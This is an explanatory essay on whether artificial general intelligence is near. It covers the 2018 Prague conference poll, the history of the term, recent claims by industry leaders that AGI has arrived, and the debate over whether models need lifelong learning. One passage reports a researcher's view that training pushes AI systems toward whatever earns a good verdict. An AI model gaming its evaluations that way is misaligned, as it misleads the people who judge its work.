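# Is artificial general intelligence near? Expert views on what counts as general AI and on lifelong learning

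## What experts said in Prague in 2018, and the terms the question needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, means artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability, unlike a program that can only play chess or read X-rays. Researchers disagree about its exact meaning and about whether such a system is near, far off or already running. Much of the disagreement is about learning. People keep acquiring skills all their lives, while most AI systems stop learning when their developers finish training them. Lifelong learning is the ability of a system to keep learning throughout its use without losing what it knew before. Some researchers think this matters more than general AI.

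All these disagreements came up in Prague in late August 2018, at the Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence. Its chair, Tarek Besold, had combined three existing meetings: one on AGI, one on computer architectures modelled on biology, and one on joining neural networks to symbolic reasoning. GoodAI, the research company that hosted the event, reports on its *HLAI Conference* page that over 500 people attended, with more than 40 expert speakers from companies, universities and bodies such as the United Nations.

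### The poll

GoodAI and SingularityNET, two companies that work on general AI, polled the attendees. According to the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*, which carries a Futurism news report, 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within 10 years, 28% thought it would take 20 years, and 2% thought it would never exist. About a third gave some other answer.

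These numbers are hard to interpret. Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018) reports that the largest group, "nearly 40%", answered five to ten years, which is not the same as "within 10 years". It also says they expected AGI, while the Futurism report says they expected human-level AI. Neither account gives the number of respondents. GoodAI's *Shaping a global survey on AGI* (2018) describes a survey it ran at the conference as practice for a later worldwide one. If this was the same poll, GoodAI did not give it much weight either.

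People in Prague commonly used "AGI" and "human-level AI" interchangeably. Futurism's reporter described human-level AI as either the last stop before AGI or the same thing, depending on whom one asked. Marek Rosa, the head of GoodAI, wrote "general AI / human-level AI" in his blog post about the event, *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018*.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed randomly selected attendees of the Prague conference and of two mainstream machine learning conferences in Stockholm in the summer of 2018. It received 164 complete responses, 45 of them from Prague. The questionnaire avoided the terms "AGI" and "human-level" and asked how many years it would take until AI could do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. Across all three conferences, the median estimate was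 50 years for an even chance of a single, broadly capable system that could do 99% of those tasks.

The Prague attendees expected every scenario sooner than the Stockholm attendees did, and with less uncertainty. This held after the researchers controlled for job, region and gender. For the 99% system, the regression coefficient on the logarithm of the forecast was −0.774. If that is the natural logarithm, the Prague attendees expected a wait less than half as long. People who travel to a conference on human-level AI tend to think it is coming, so the poll is better evidence about that community than about AI researchers in general.

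### What the speakers said

Futurism also collected statements from panels, talks and interviews, and these are more useful than the percentages because some of the speakers gave reasons. Irakli Beridze, who ran the United Nations' centre for AI and robotics, saw "absolutely no indication that we are anywhere near AGI" and added that it might never come. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk thought that it was maybe possible within 50 years. John Langford, a researcher at Microsoft, expected to see it in his lifetime if he was lucky. Rosa thought "we are almost there": he would not name a number of years, but it could happen any day. Ben Goertzel, the head of SingularityNET, believed that it was less than ten years away and that it needed no fundamentally new algorithms. (On the last day several speakers also threw out dates, some of them as jokes.)

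Langford and Goertzel both thought the difficulty lay in connecting the parts of an AI system, although Goertzel expected this to take years and Langford perhaps a lifetime. Goertzel thought the core algorithms already existed and researchers had to connect them in different ways. Langford said that planning on its own was "pretty well solved", but that planning that works together with machine learning was not.

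Hava Siegelmann, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, disagreed with Rosa. She did not think "we're almost there" in the technology. She also questioned the target itself, saying, "I think general AI is almost a branding for a very general idea." She called lifelong learning an example of that idea, but "a very particular type of AI". She said that it was very well defined and had a clear direction, that "there is a metric", and that researchers already knew its theoretical foundation and how nature does it. She thought that they could reach it "in a close time".

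That is a lot of claims for a few sentences:

- General AI is not close.
- The term is almost a brand name, without a definite thing behind it.
- Lifelong learning is well defined, with a known theory, a working example in nature and a way to measure progress, and it is reachable soon.

Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. Beridze agreed that general AI was nowhere in sight, but he talked about AGI as something that might or might not ever exist, which suggests he did not see it as just a brand. Someone else could find the term very vague and still believe that whatever people mean by it will arrive soon. Siegelmann's two claims about general AI are also in slight tension, because it is hard to say how far away general AI is if the term has no definite meaning. She can hold both if general AI is far off on every sensible reading of the term, but she did not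 argue for that in the published remark.

It is also possible to accept some parts of her claim about lifelong learning and reject others. Animals prove that lifelong learning is possible, but their existence doesn't show an engineer how to build it. Researchers can use a metric to measure their progress, but even a good metric can show little progress for decades. So a critic could accept the definition, the theory and the metric and still reject "soon". Or the critic could also accept "soon" and use it against her first claim, by arguing that if learning on the job is the main thing AI lacks, quick success there would bring general AI close too.

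### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, was the first person known to have used the term "artificial general intelligence", in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. He used it for machines that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do the work of a human mind in almost any part of "industrial or military operations". His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. The systems did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious. He worried that they could replace people, and that their owners could copy them without educating each copy for 20 years.

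*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), quotes Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military". The shortened version reads like a general remark about minds, although the original was about which jobs a machine could take over.

A few years later, people who had not heard of Gubrud came up with the term again. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about powerful, broadly capable AI and needed a title. They had been using "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (The DeepMind paper, which Legg co-wrote, dates this to 2001.) Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less. He still finds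 fault with all three words, especially "general", because no real system will ever be totally general. This history lends some support to Siegelmann's quip about branding, since the phrase caught on as a book title despite the editor's reservations.

The book did give the phrase some content, though. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2006) described systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to handle problems that they "didn't know about at the time of their creation". In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that only a system that can learn can be intelligent, and they singled out "autonomous and incremental learning". Two of the five abilities they thought an AGI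 should have concern learning. It should learn from its environment, other systems and teachers, and it should get better at new types of problem as it gains experience with them. They also conceded that human intelligence is "not all that general", since so much of it serves tasks that evolution prepared people for, such as vision and social life.

By this definition, a machine that could not learn after its makers finished it would not be AGI, however much it knew. Lifelong learning would therefore be one requirement for general AI, which fits Siegelmann's description of it as an example of the bigger idea. But neither Gubrud nor the two editors specified how the learning had to happen or where in the machine the results had to be stored, which matters now, though it hardly did in the 2000s.

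The meaning of AGI has shifted since 2018. In September 2026, OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its new model, Astra. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser responds by asking what the term still means. He writes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. He also distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is, which people now tend to confuse. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models could barely hold a conversation even though people could ask them for almost anything.

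### How a language model learns, and when it stops

Most current claims about AGI are based on large language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, software feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network computes a probability for every word that could come next (strictly, every token, which may be a word or a piece of one). The software checks how much probability the network gave the actual next word, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that word more likely.

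The penalty *L* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right word. Each step replaces the weights *w* with *w* − *η*∇*L*, where ∇*L* points in the direction in which the penalty rises fastest and *η* is a small step size. Over trillions of words, the weights come to encode grammar, facts and some skill at reasoning, because these help the network guess the next word. Developers then adjust the same weights further by training the model on sample answers and on scores for good and bad results.

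After that the developers stop training the model, and in most products the weights stay fixed, or "frozen". When somebody uses the model, the network uses *w* and the text so far to compute the probability of each possible next word. The software picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the network again. None of this changes *w*, so the model has the same weights after ten million questions as it had before the first.

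A veterinary clinic might use such a model to reply to messages from pet owners. What the model learned in training, such as English and the fact that chocolate is bad for dogs, is stored in its weights. Its context window is the text and other input it can take into account at one time, which here means the clinic's instructions, the price list, and the current exchange with the owner. If the staff paste in three appointment reminders written in the clinic's chatty style, the model produces a fourth in the same style. This is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to material in its context window while its weights stay fixed. The model stops matching the style once the reminders drop out of the window.

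The clinic can get around this with external memory, which means notes, files or databases that the system writes and rereads. For example, a file might record that a certain spaniel bites and that nobody operates on Wednesdays. When a message about the spaniel arrives, the software copies that note back into the context window, without changing the weights the developer supplied.

After a year at the same desk, by contrast, a human receptionist can tell from the way an owner describes a cough that the animal has to come in now, even if she has rarely dealt with that species, and she still remembers how to take a payment. This is much nearer to what researchers mean by lifelong learning, also called continual learning. DARPA's *L2M*, the page of a research programme that has since ended, sets the goal as systems that "learn continuously during execution", become more expert as they work,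 and apply old skills to new situations without forgetting what they learned earlier. Avoiding forgetting is hard for neural networks because the same weights serve many tasks, so changing them for a new task can ruin performance on an old one. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting.

Could a good enough file of notes match what the receptionist has? Burnell and colleagues list learning and memory as separate abilities. They define memory as storing and retrieving information over time, which the clinic's file clearly does. Learning is acquiring "new knowledge, skills, or understanding" through experience, study or instruction. It is harder to say whether the file does this, since a note about a spaniel is knowledge but not obviously a skill. They also want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, rather than the model alone. They admit this is awkward, because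 how intelligent a model seems will then depend partly on its harness, the software around it, just as a person might seem cleverer with a calculator.

Siegelmann's remark leaves open three questions that researchers and company heads still disagree about in 2026. Is general AI close? Is the term definite enough that people could agree general AI had arrived? And is lifelong learning a short path to it, and can anyone measure progress along that path?

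## The view that general AI is here or a few years away

When Rosa said in Prague that general AI could arrive any day, he was one of the most optimistic people there. Eight years later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, says it has arrived, and some academics said so before him. Other optimists think AI systems still lack something important but expect researchers to supply it within a few years. The claim that general AI is already here is mostly about what the term means and which abilities it requires. Someone who agrees with every complaint about today's systems can still predict that research will soon produce it.

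### Why language might have been enough

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Stanford computer scientist Peter Norvig compared the language models of the time with older AI programs that each did one job. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments, and Deep Blue only played chess. They thought even a system trained on many tasks was narrow, because its engineers had picked all the tasks beforehand.

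A language model, by contrast, will attempt any task that a user can put into words. They describe five ways in which such models are general: topics, kinds of task, kinds of input (images and sometimes sound as well as text), languages, and "instructability". Instructability, which is in-context learning, matters most to their argument because it extends the range of tasks from those in the training data to any that a person can describe.

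They qualified this claim, writing that the models were competent at nearly any information task that people can do, provided that someone can pose and answer it in ordinary language and measure the result. This excludes physical work such as fixing a sink, and also much office work that nobody knows how to score. They also admitted that the models invented court cases and got simple arithmetic wrong. In response, they compared the models with ENIAC, the computer of 1945. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than today's computers, but it could follow loops and conditional instructions, which made it general-purpose, and people now recognise it as the first machine of its kind.

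Agüera y Arcas told Musser in September 2026 that learning to predict the next word makes a system general, as learning to play chess does not, because text can be about anything, and so can the knowledge that helps a network guess the next word. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system which masters it gains a much broader capacity. In humans, language is more separate from other abilities. People who lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage can still do maths, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas sees no clean separation between language and reasoning in a language model.

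This explains well where the breadth came from, but it is less useful for deciding when AGI arrived, because Agüera y Arcas treats skill and generality as separate dimensions. A system can therefore be general and bad at nearly everything. Todd uses the same two dimensions in *Do we already have AGI?* and suggests GPT-2, a much earlier and weaker model, as a possible example of "general and weak". If breadth is all that counts, AGI may have arrived years before anyone noticed, and its arrival tells us little about what machines can do.

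### Adding skill to breadth

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, made a stronger claim in a comment in *Nature*. The four of them work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. According to Johnson, who wrote the University of California's account of the comment, they required depth as well as breadth, meaning strong performance within each domain. They then sorted the evidence into three tiers:

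- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025 another San Diego team found that judges in a Turing test took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
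- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They concluded that the best language models had reached the first two tiers. They argued that the third cannot be required for general intelligence, since hardly any human reaches it.

Most of their replies to critics compare the model with an individual person. They answer the objection that models make things up by pointing out that people have false memories. They answer the objection that models have no bodies with the example of Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and whom nobody thought less intelligent for it. This is a strong argument because a critic has to name a requirement that every intelligent person meets and models fail.

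Philosophers discussed the argument in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story noticed that the four defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, yet when critics pointed to tasks that involve moving a body, the four called that demand anthropocentric, although their own definition had made humans the standard. Tim Maudlin objected that a big enough table, listing a suitable reply to every possible typed input, would pass any typed test without being intelligent. He also thinks that when we infer from people's behavior that they are intelligent, our knowledge that they have brains like ours is proper evidence rather than bias.

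Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already replied to objections like Maudlin's. They call a criticism "prescriptive" if it says that a system must pass a test and also be built in a particular way, and they reject such criticisms. If the test isn't good enough, they say, people should improve it. This seems right about what a system can do, since an employer would not care how the table worked. But the *Nature* comment was about intelligence, and their reply doesn't answer Maudlin on whether the system is intelligent.

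### Breadth without lasting learning

The models in these arguments have fixed weights. So would the older definitions count them as AGI?

Language models meet part of what Goertzel and Pennachin asked for in 2006. A model can handle problems its makers didn't know about when they trained it, if someone describes them in the context window. The two editors also wanted improvement with experience, but a model's improvement lasts only until the material drops out of the window. They wanted autonomous self-control too, and the *Nature* comment concedes that language models do not form independent goals. It compares the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it only answered questions.

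Gubrud's 1997 definition is harder to meet, because it requires a machine that could do the work of a human mind in running a mine or a factory. In early 2026, Todd judged that nearly anyone could still beat AI systems at running a project longer than about two days, and at learning from experience over more than about a week. Some of his examples are now dated, though this does not affect his point about learning. He complained that models often failed at simple web navigation, but OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, has since scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer.

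A Google DeepMind team that included Legg proposed a compromise in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They described AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and divided it into levels. According to Todd, the paper and its 2025 update classed the models of the time as "emerging AGI" but not "competent AGI", which means matching the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could therefore point out that even this scale uses the word AGI for its lowest level.

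The *Nature* comment also addresses learning. To critics who say that models need far more data than children do, the four reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. That is fair, but it concerns how quickly a system learned in the past. The objection about lifelong learning is that a model with frozen weights can't keep learning, as the slow chess master can, except through notes and whatever fits in its context window. Johnson reports that the four also dismiss demands for "instant learning" as more than we ask of people. But we ask nearly everyone to get better at their job over a year, which doesn't require instant learning.

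David Duffy, one of the commenters, gave a better defence. He compared language models to people with neurological deficits, such as patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who cannot recall previous conversations. He doesn't think that such a deficit stops someone from being generally intelligent. If he is right, a system could be generally intelligent without lasting learning, but it may well need lasting learning to do general work, since most people with a severe memory disorder could not run Gubrud's factory. The older definitions mostly required a system that could do the work, or at least improve with practice, so breadth alone does not meet that standard.

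### What Huang and Brockman meant

Huang has said more than once that AGI has arrived. He said so on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026, using a measure that Fortune (2026) reported came from Fridman: whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. But according to R&D World, Huang had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars before it "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%.

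This definition at least includes a number, but it is a strange measure of generality, because a hit app needs luck and a few particular skills, and almost no human has made one worth a billion dollars. It also isn't clear that any AI has met it. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, says that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that "it's a hypothetical" until one person with a model, or an agent alone, has done it.

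On an earnings call later in the year, according to TechSpot, Huang called the AGI milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, a claim that is hard to square with the word "general". Then on 6 September, three days after OpenAI released Astra, he posted "AGI has arrived." The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he gave no definition this time. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He plainly did, since Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and had sold the chips used to train Astra. That incentive doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to want evidence from someone else.

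Within the same year, OpenAI president Greg Brockman went from saying AGI would arrive soon to coming close to saying it was already here. R&D World reports that in the spring he said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He described it as a system that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though its abilities would still be jagged, or very uneven. A researcher could test a system against that description by listing computer tasks and seeing which ones it fails.

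Brockman's September statements are much harder to test. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of the press briefing for Astra, where Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect (an earlier agreement with Microsoft had depended on it) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". A poll could test that claim, but it would only measure people's opinions.

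The Next Web reports that Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it gives as systems generally smarter than humans. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither he nor Huang had specified a definition, test or threshold, and Brockman's quoted remarks fit that finding better. The Next Web's version also differs from the charter's wording, which Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows, and 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks. These are large achievements for a machine, but they don't show that it outperforms people at most paid work, and OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim AGI.

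A claim can be checked without an exact threshold if it is clear what is being measured. Chen and colleagues are right that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. The same is true of "tall", but someone who calls a building tall is talking about height, which other people can measure. Similarly, the *Nature* comment sets out tiers that a critic can go through and dispute. Huang didn't say in his September post what he was measuring, so no result could count against his claim.

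### Who is moving the bar?

Marcus has opposed these claims since they first appeared. *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) puts Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay in a line of breathless predictions going back to Marvin Minsky, who apparently thought in the 1960s that a summer's work would solve computer vision. Marcus's main objection, which he says he first made in 1998, is that these systems often fail on things unlike those in their training data. His examples in an October 2025 talk, reported by R&D World, included a model that could not label the parts of an elephant. If he is right about the general pattern, it undermines Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay, which rests on models' competence at tasks nobody trained them to do.

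People who hold this view reply that critics keep raising the standard for general AI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig granted that new tests which models fail are useful, but they advised critics to wait a few weeks before calling AI "hype" again because newer models were passing such tests so quickly. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between human and machine after every advance, as it did with chess and Go. He adds that the leading companies are now trying to erase the distinction, and Huang's short-lived app suggests that people can also lower the standard.

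Marcus has committed himself to a specific standard. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten very different tasks, and the AGI Society reports that they would take success at eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Roytburg says a well-educated adult can do such tasks, and her examples include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours, and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Very few well-educated adults have written an Oscar-calibre screenplay, so on that item Chen and colleagues fairly complain that machines are held to a higher standard than people. The video game is a reasonable demand because teenagers regularly master new games that quickly.

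It can also be legitimate to raise the standard for general AI by setting a better test when passing the old one turns out to mean less than people thought. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig noted that models could pass law and medical exams without being qualified to practise. A human who passes probably has many related skills, whereas developers may have tuned the model to the types of question on the exam.

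### Why it might come soon

Those who expect general AI soon argue that, even if critics are right that something important is missing, AI will speed up the search for it because AI is becoming useful for AI research. Todd rejects the view that general AI is already here but takes this possibility seriously. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, a system that can do AI research might appear before one that can do most other jobs. It would then help to build better systems, and fully general AI could follow soon after. He gave about a 25% chance that AI could automate AI research before 2029. He suggests that this has happened when a company's progress would slow down more if it stopped using the AI than if it fired all its human researchers.

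OpenAI's evidence for such a loop comes largely from stories about its own work. Brockman told Stratechery that the company used its model to help design a chip called Jalapeño. About a month before a deadline, the team chose to get more changes from the model rather than study the ones it had already made, since they could verify that the design was correct without understanding each change. When they read through the changes later, they found a number that had been on their own list but that they would never have got round to. In the interview that R&D World reports, he also says that improving the first stage of training makes all the later stages easier, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes as it learns by trial and error.

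The chip story shows real savings in labour, but the engineers already knew that some of those improvements were worth making, and they could check the results automatically. Research into how a network can keep learning for years may have neither advantage. Nobody has a list of the right ideas, and a researcher might have to watch a system for a long time to see whether it has forgotten anything.

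Brockman cautions that AI always takes a little longer than expected to become good at a new kind of work, and that OpenAI is short of computing power. If experiments have to wait for chips, more AI researchers with more ideas will help less. He also said that safety, security and alignment (getting a system to do what people intend) were "becoming almost the bottleneck to development". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further on the day of Huang's post. According to The Next Web, he argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, and he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. The argument that general AI is near assumes that companies will instead use their faster research to speed up development.

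Investors do not seem to expect an explosion either. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that if AI were about to raise economic growth enormously, real interest rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. They have risen three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra added little. This is evidence against huge growth soon. It is weaker evidence against general AI itself, which could arrive and take years to change the economy, and markets can be wrong.

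The best-known optimist about lifelong learning is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes him as saying in August 2025 that there was "some evidence" that continual learning was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". The quoted remark doesn't include the evidence. Amodei is well placed to know about unpublished results, but he also has a company to promote, so outsiders will have to wait to judge his claim.

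Some optimists doubt that researchers need to solve the problem directly. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects companies to get something indistinguishable from human learning "for free" if they just keep scaling up their systems. Brockman thinks it is a detail whether memories end up in the weights or in a scratchpad the system writes to, as long as the system can learn from you and adapt to what you need. He was surprised by how far the scratchpad had gone. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. His prediction is the easiest to check because it has a date, though people may still disagree about what counts as "satisfying".

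## The view that general AI is missing the ability to keep learning

Brockman and Lambert think lasting learning is a detail, or will come with bigger systems. Dwarkesh Patel thinks its absence explains why companies still pay people to do work that language models seem able to do. Patel hosts a podcast about AI and isn't a researcher, but several researchers have answered his argument at length, and some well-known ones agree with at least part of it.

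### Why Patel still hires a human

When Patel (2025) published *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small language model tools for his podcast. He wanted them to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post, and sometimes write an essay with him passage by passage. He rated the results five out of ten, even though these are short tasks with text as both input and output, which should suit a language model very well.

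His explanation is that employees are useful less for their raw intelligence than for how they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. His editors became very good by noticing many small things about what he and his audience like, without anyone designing a training exercise for each one. A model may start out better than the average person at many tasks, but its user can't give it feedback that lasts.

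A model does learn something during a session. When Patel writes an essay with one, its first suggestions are bad, so he rewrites a whole paragraph and shows it his version. It then starts making good suggestions, but it has lost its sense of his style by the end of the session.

Patel thinks written notes can't make up for an AI's inability to keep learning, just as no notes, however polished, could teach a beginner to play the saxophone well. He imagines a teacher who sends each student away at her first mistake, then gives the next beginner detailed notes on what went wrong before she tries to play Charlie Parker. He had seen a milder version of the problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which condenses a long session into a summary. Afterwards it would often undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it.

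Patel concludes that automating office work will have to wait until models can keep learning. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that companies could automate white-collar jobs within five years even if AI progress stalled, because it is easy enough to collect data on each task. Patel guessed that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stalled.

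In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added a story about a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel objects that her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and that a job contains a hundred such tasks, which change from day to day. He argues that it would not be worthwhile to build a training pipeline for each of them, while a person can learn them from a few remarks. This is a better example than the saxophone because it is ordinary work and a machine doesn't need a body to do it.

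Patel also points out that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job, because a humanlike learner could pick up Excel at work. This argument is weaker than the one about the biologist, because a company might find it cheaper to teach Excel once than in every office separately, and it has products to sell this year regardless of what it expects in three years. Patel accepts that it makes sense to train models on common tools, but he thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company.

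### Is Patel just using the models badly?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, answered the June essay point by point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He called the essay-writing problem a "Skill Issue", slang for blaming the user. He argued that if a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save a set of them and paste it in at the start of every session. Programmers could protect an improvement by explaining it in a code comment, as they already do for each other. He also thought that stored memories or small add-on adjustments to the model's weights could handle such preferences.

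Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under Patel's essay that he thought simple fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and a little reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) would solve the podcast tasks. Companies just didn't offer this as an easy feature. If he and Zvi are right, Patel's trouble with his transcripts came from a gap in the products on sale in 2025 and isn't good evidence of a fundamental limit.

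The saxophone example is harder to answer. Zvi replied that a teacher of machines has advantages that a music teacher lacks. The notes can run to millions of words, the student can build tools, and the teacher can return the student to the same mental state as often as she likes. He was confident that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. That would satisfy someone who only wanted the music, but Zvi would be doing most of the learning, and Patel wanted an assistant that would get better without a software project for every skill. Zvi answered that people forget how much work goes into a human employee. Many new hires don't earn back their cost for years, and an American doctor needs college, four years of medical school and four years of residency. Few companies have found it worthwhile to invest that much in one AI worker.

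Patel's analogy also assumes that every student is a beginner. A professional saxophonist can sit in with an unfamiliar band after reading a page of notes, because she can already play. So how much notes can help an AI office worker depends on how much of the job it can do on its first day. An AI bookkeeper may be able to do most of the job by then. The biologist's job may be more like playing the saxophone, since she probably could not write down everything she sees when she recognises a macrophage.

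Greenblatt had a more basic disagreement with Patel, who had written that reinforcement learning isn't a deliberate, adaptive process like human learning. His best guess was that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that their brains then do something similar to reinforcement learning. He thought AI systems judged their own work less reliably than people do, especially once training pushes them towards whatever earns a good verdict. He also thought they learned less from each attempt, which researchers call low sample efficiency. He saw both as differences of degree that were already shrinking, so the gap might close without anyone discovering a missing ingredient.

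He also thought that the models of mid-2025 failed at most useful tasks for other reasons. At programming, they could not match a person given three hours, because they were bad at acting on their own or got confused. That limit has risen a lot since then, which may help Patel's case. As models stop failing for simpler reasons, the inability to learn from months of work should account for more of the remaining failures.

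### Does a machine have to learn as people do?

Lambert argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that Patel has the wrong goal. He considers today's systems AGI already. He compares the AI industry to aviation after engineers stopped trying to build a bird, and says it is now trying to get from the Wright brothers' plane to a 737 as fast as possible. He says language models reason, though not as people do, and will in time learn continually in their own way too. He adds that people may prefer tools that help workers to machines that replace them.

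The comparison with aircraft is fair about method, but Patel was complaining about the result, because he still has to employ somebody. An airliner carries people farther than a bird could, whereas Lambert's evidence for AI learning was much weaker. He said that ChatGPT's memory feature had become far better for him, and he expected this to start to "appear magical" with the more powerful models of the next 18 months. Patel's bottleneck matters less if the goal is to help workers rather than replace them, but then Lambert isn't contradicting him about automation.

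Lambert also quotes François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests of reasoning. Chollet asked Patel how adapting to a new task differed from learning on the fly, because the two sounded the same to him. One difference is how long the result lasts. The model that picks up Patel's style by the fifth paragraph has adapted, but it will have to do so again in the next session. The difference would mostly disappear if a session could last six months.

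In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel considers whether a model could keep what it learns in its context. He objects that the memory this requires grows with every word. For Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, he calculates that each token in the context takes up 320 kilobytes. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, and dividing the total size of its weights by that number gives only 0.075 bits per token, about 35 million times less. People also have to compress what they experience, and Patel thinks this helps them form general ideas. He concludes that what a model learns on the job has to go into its weights.

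Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, doubts that this would happen by itself. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he argues that a model can't acquire the ability by imitating people who have it. If a language model did keep learning, he says, it would be because program code collected data and updated the weights in a loop. If he is right, someone has to write that code and make it work, and Lambert is wrong to expect the result "for free".

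### Different things called learning

Patel conflates personalisation with learning a skill. An assistant that remembers he hates long sentences has learned about one person, and the replies from Zvi and Greenblatt deal with that quite well. Notes are a much less convincing substitute for gaining a skill, as the saxophonist does, or as an assistant would if it became a better editor over six months.

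Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both list the lack of continual learning among several shortcomings of current AI. Karpathy has compared language models to people with amnesia, as Duffy did in defending them. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), he expected a decade of work on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, because of models' "cognitive deficits" and the limits of reinforcement learning. Patel's site quotes him as calling the problems difficult but "tractable". In New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis named three gaps: continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. If these are separate problems, a model that learned from every working day could still plan badly or perform inconsistently.

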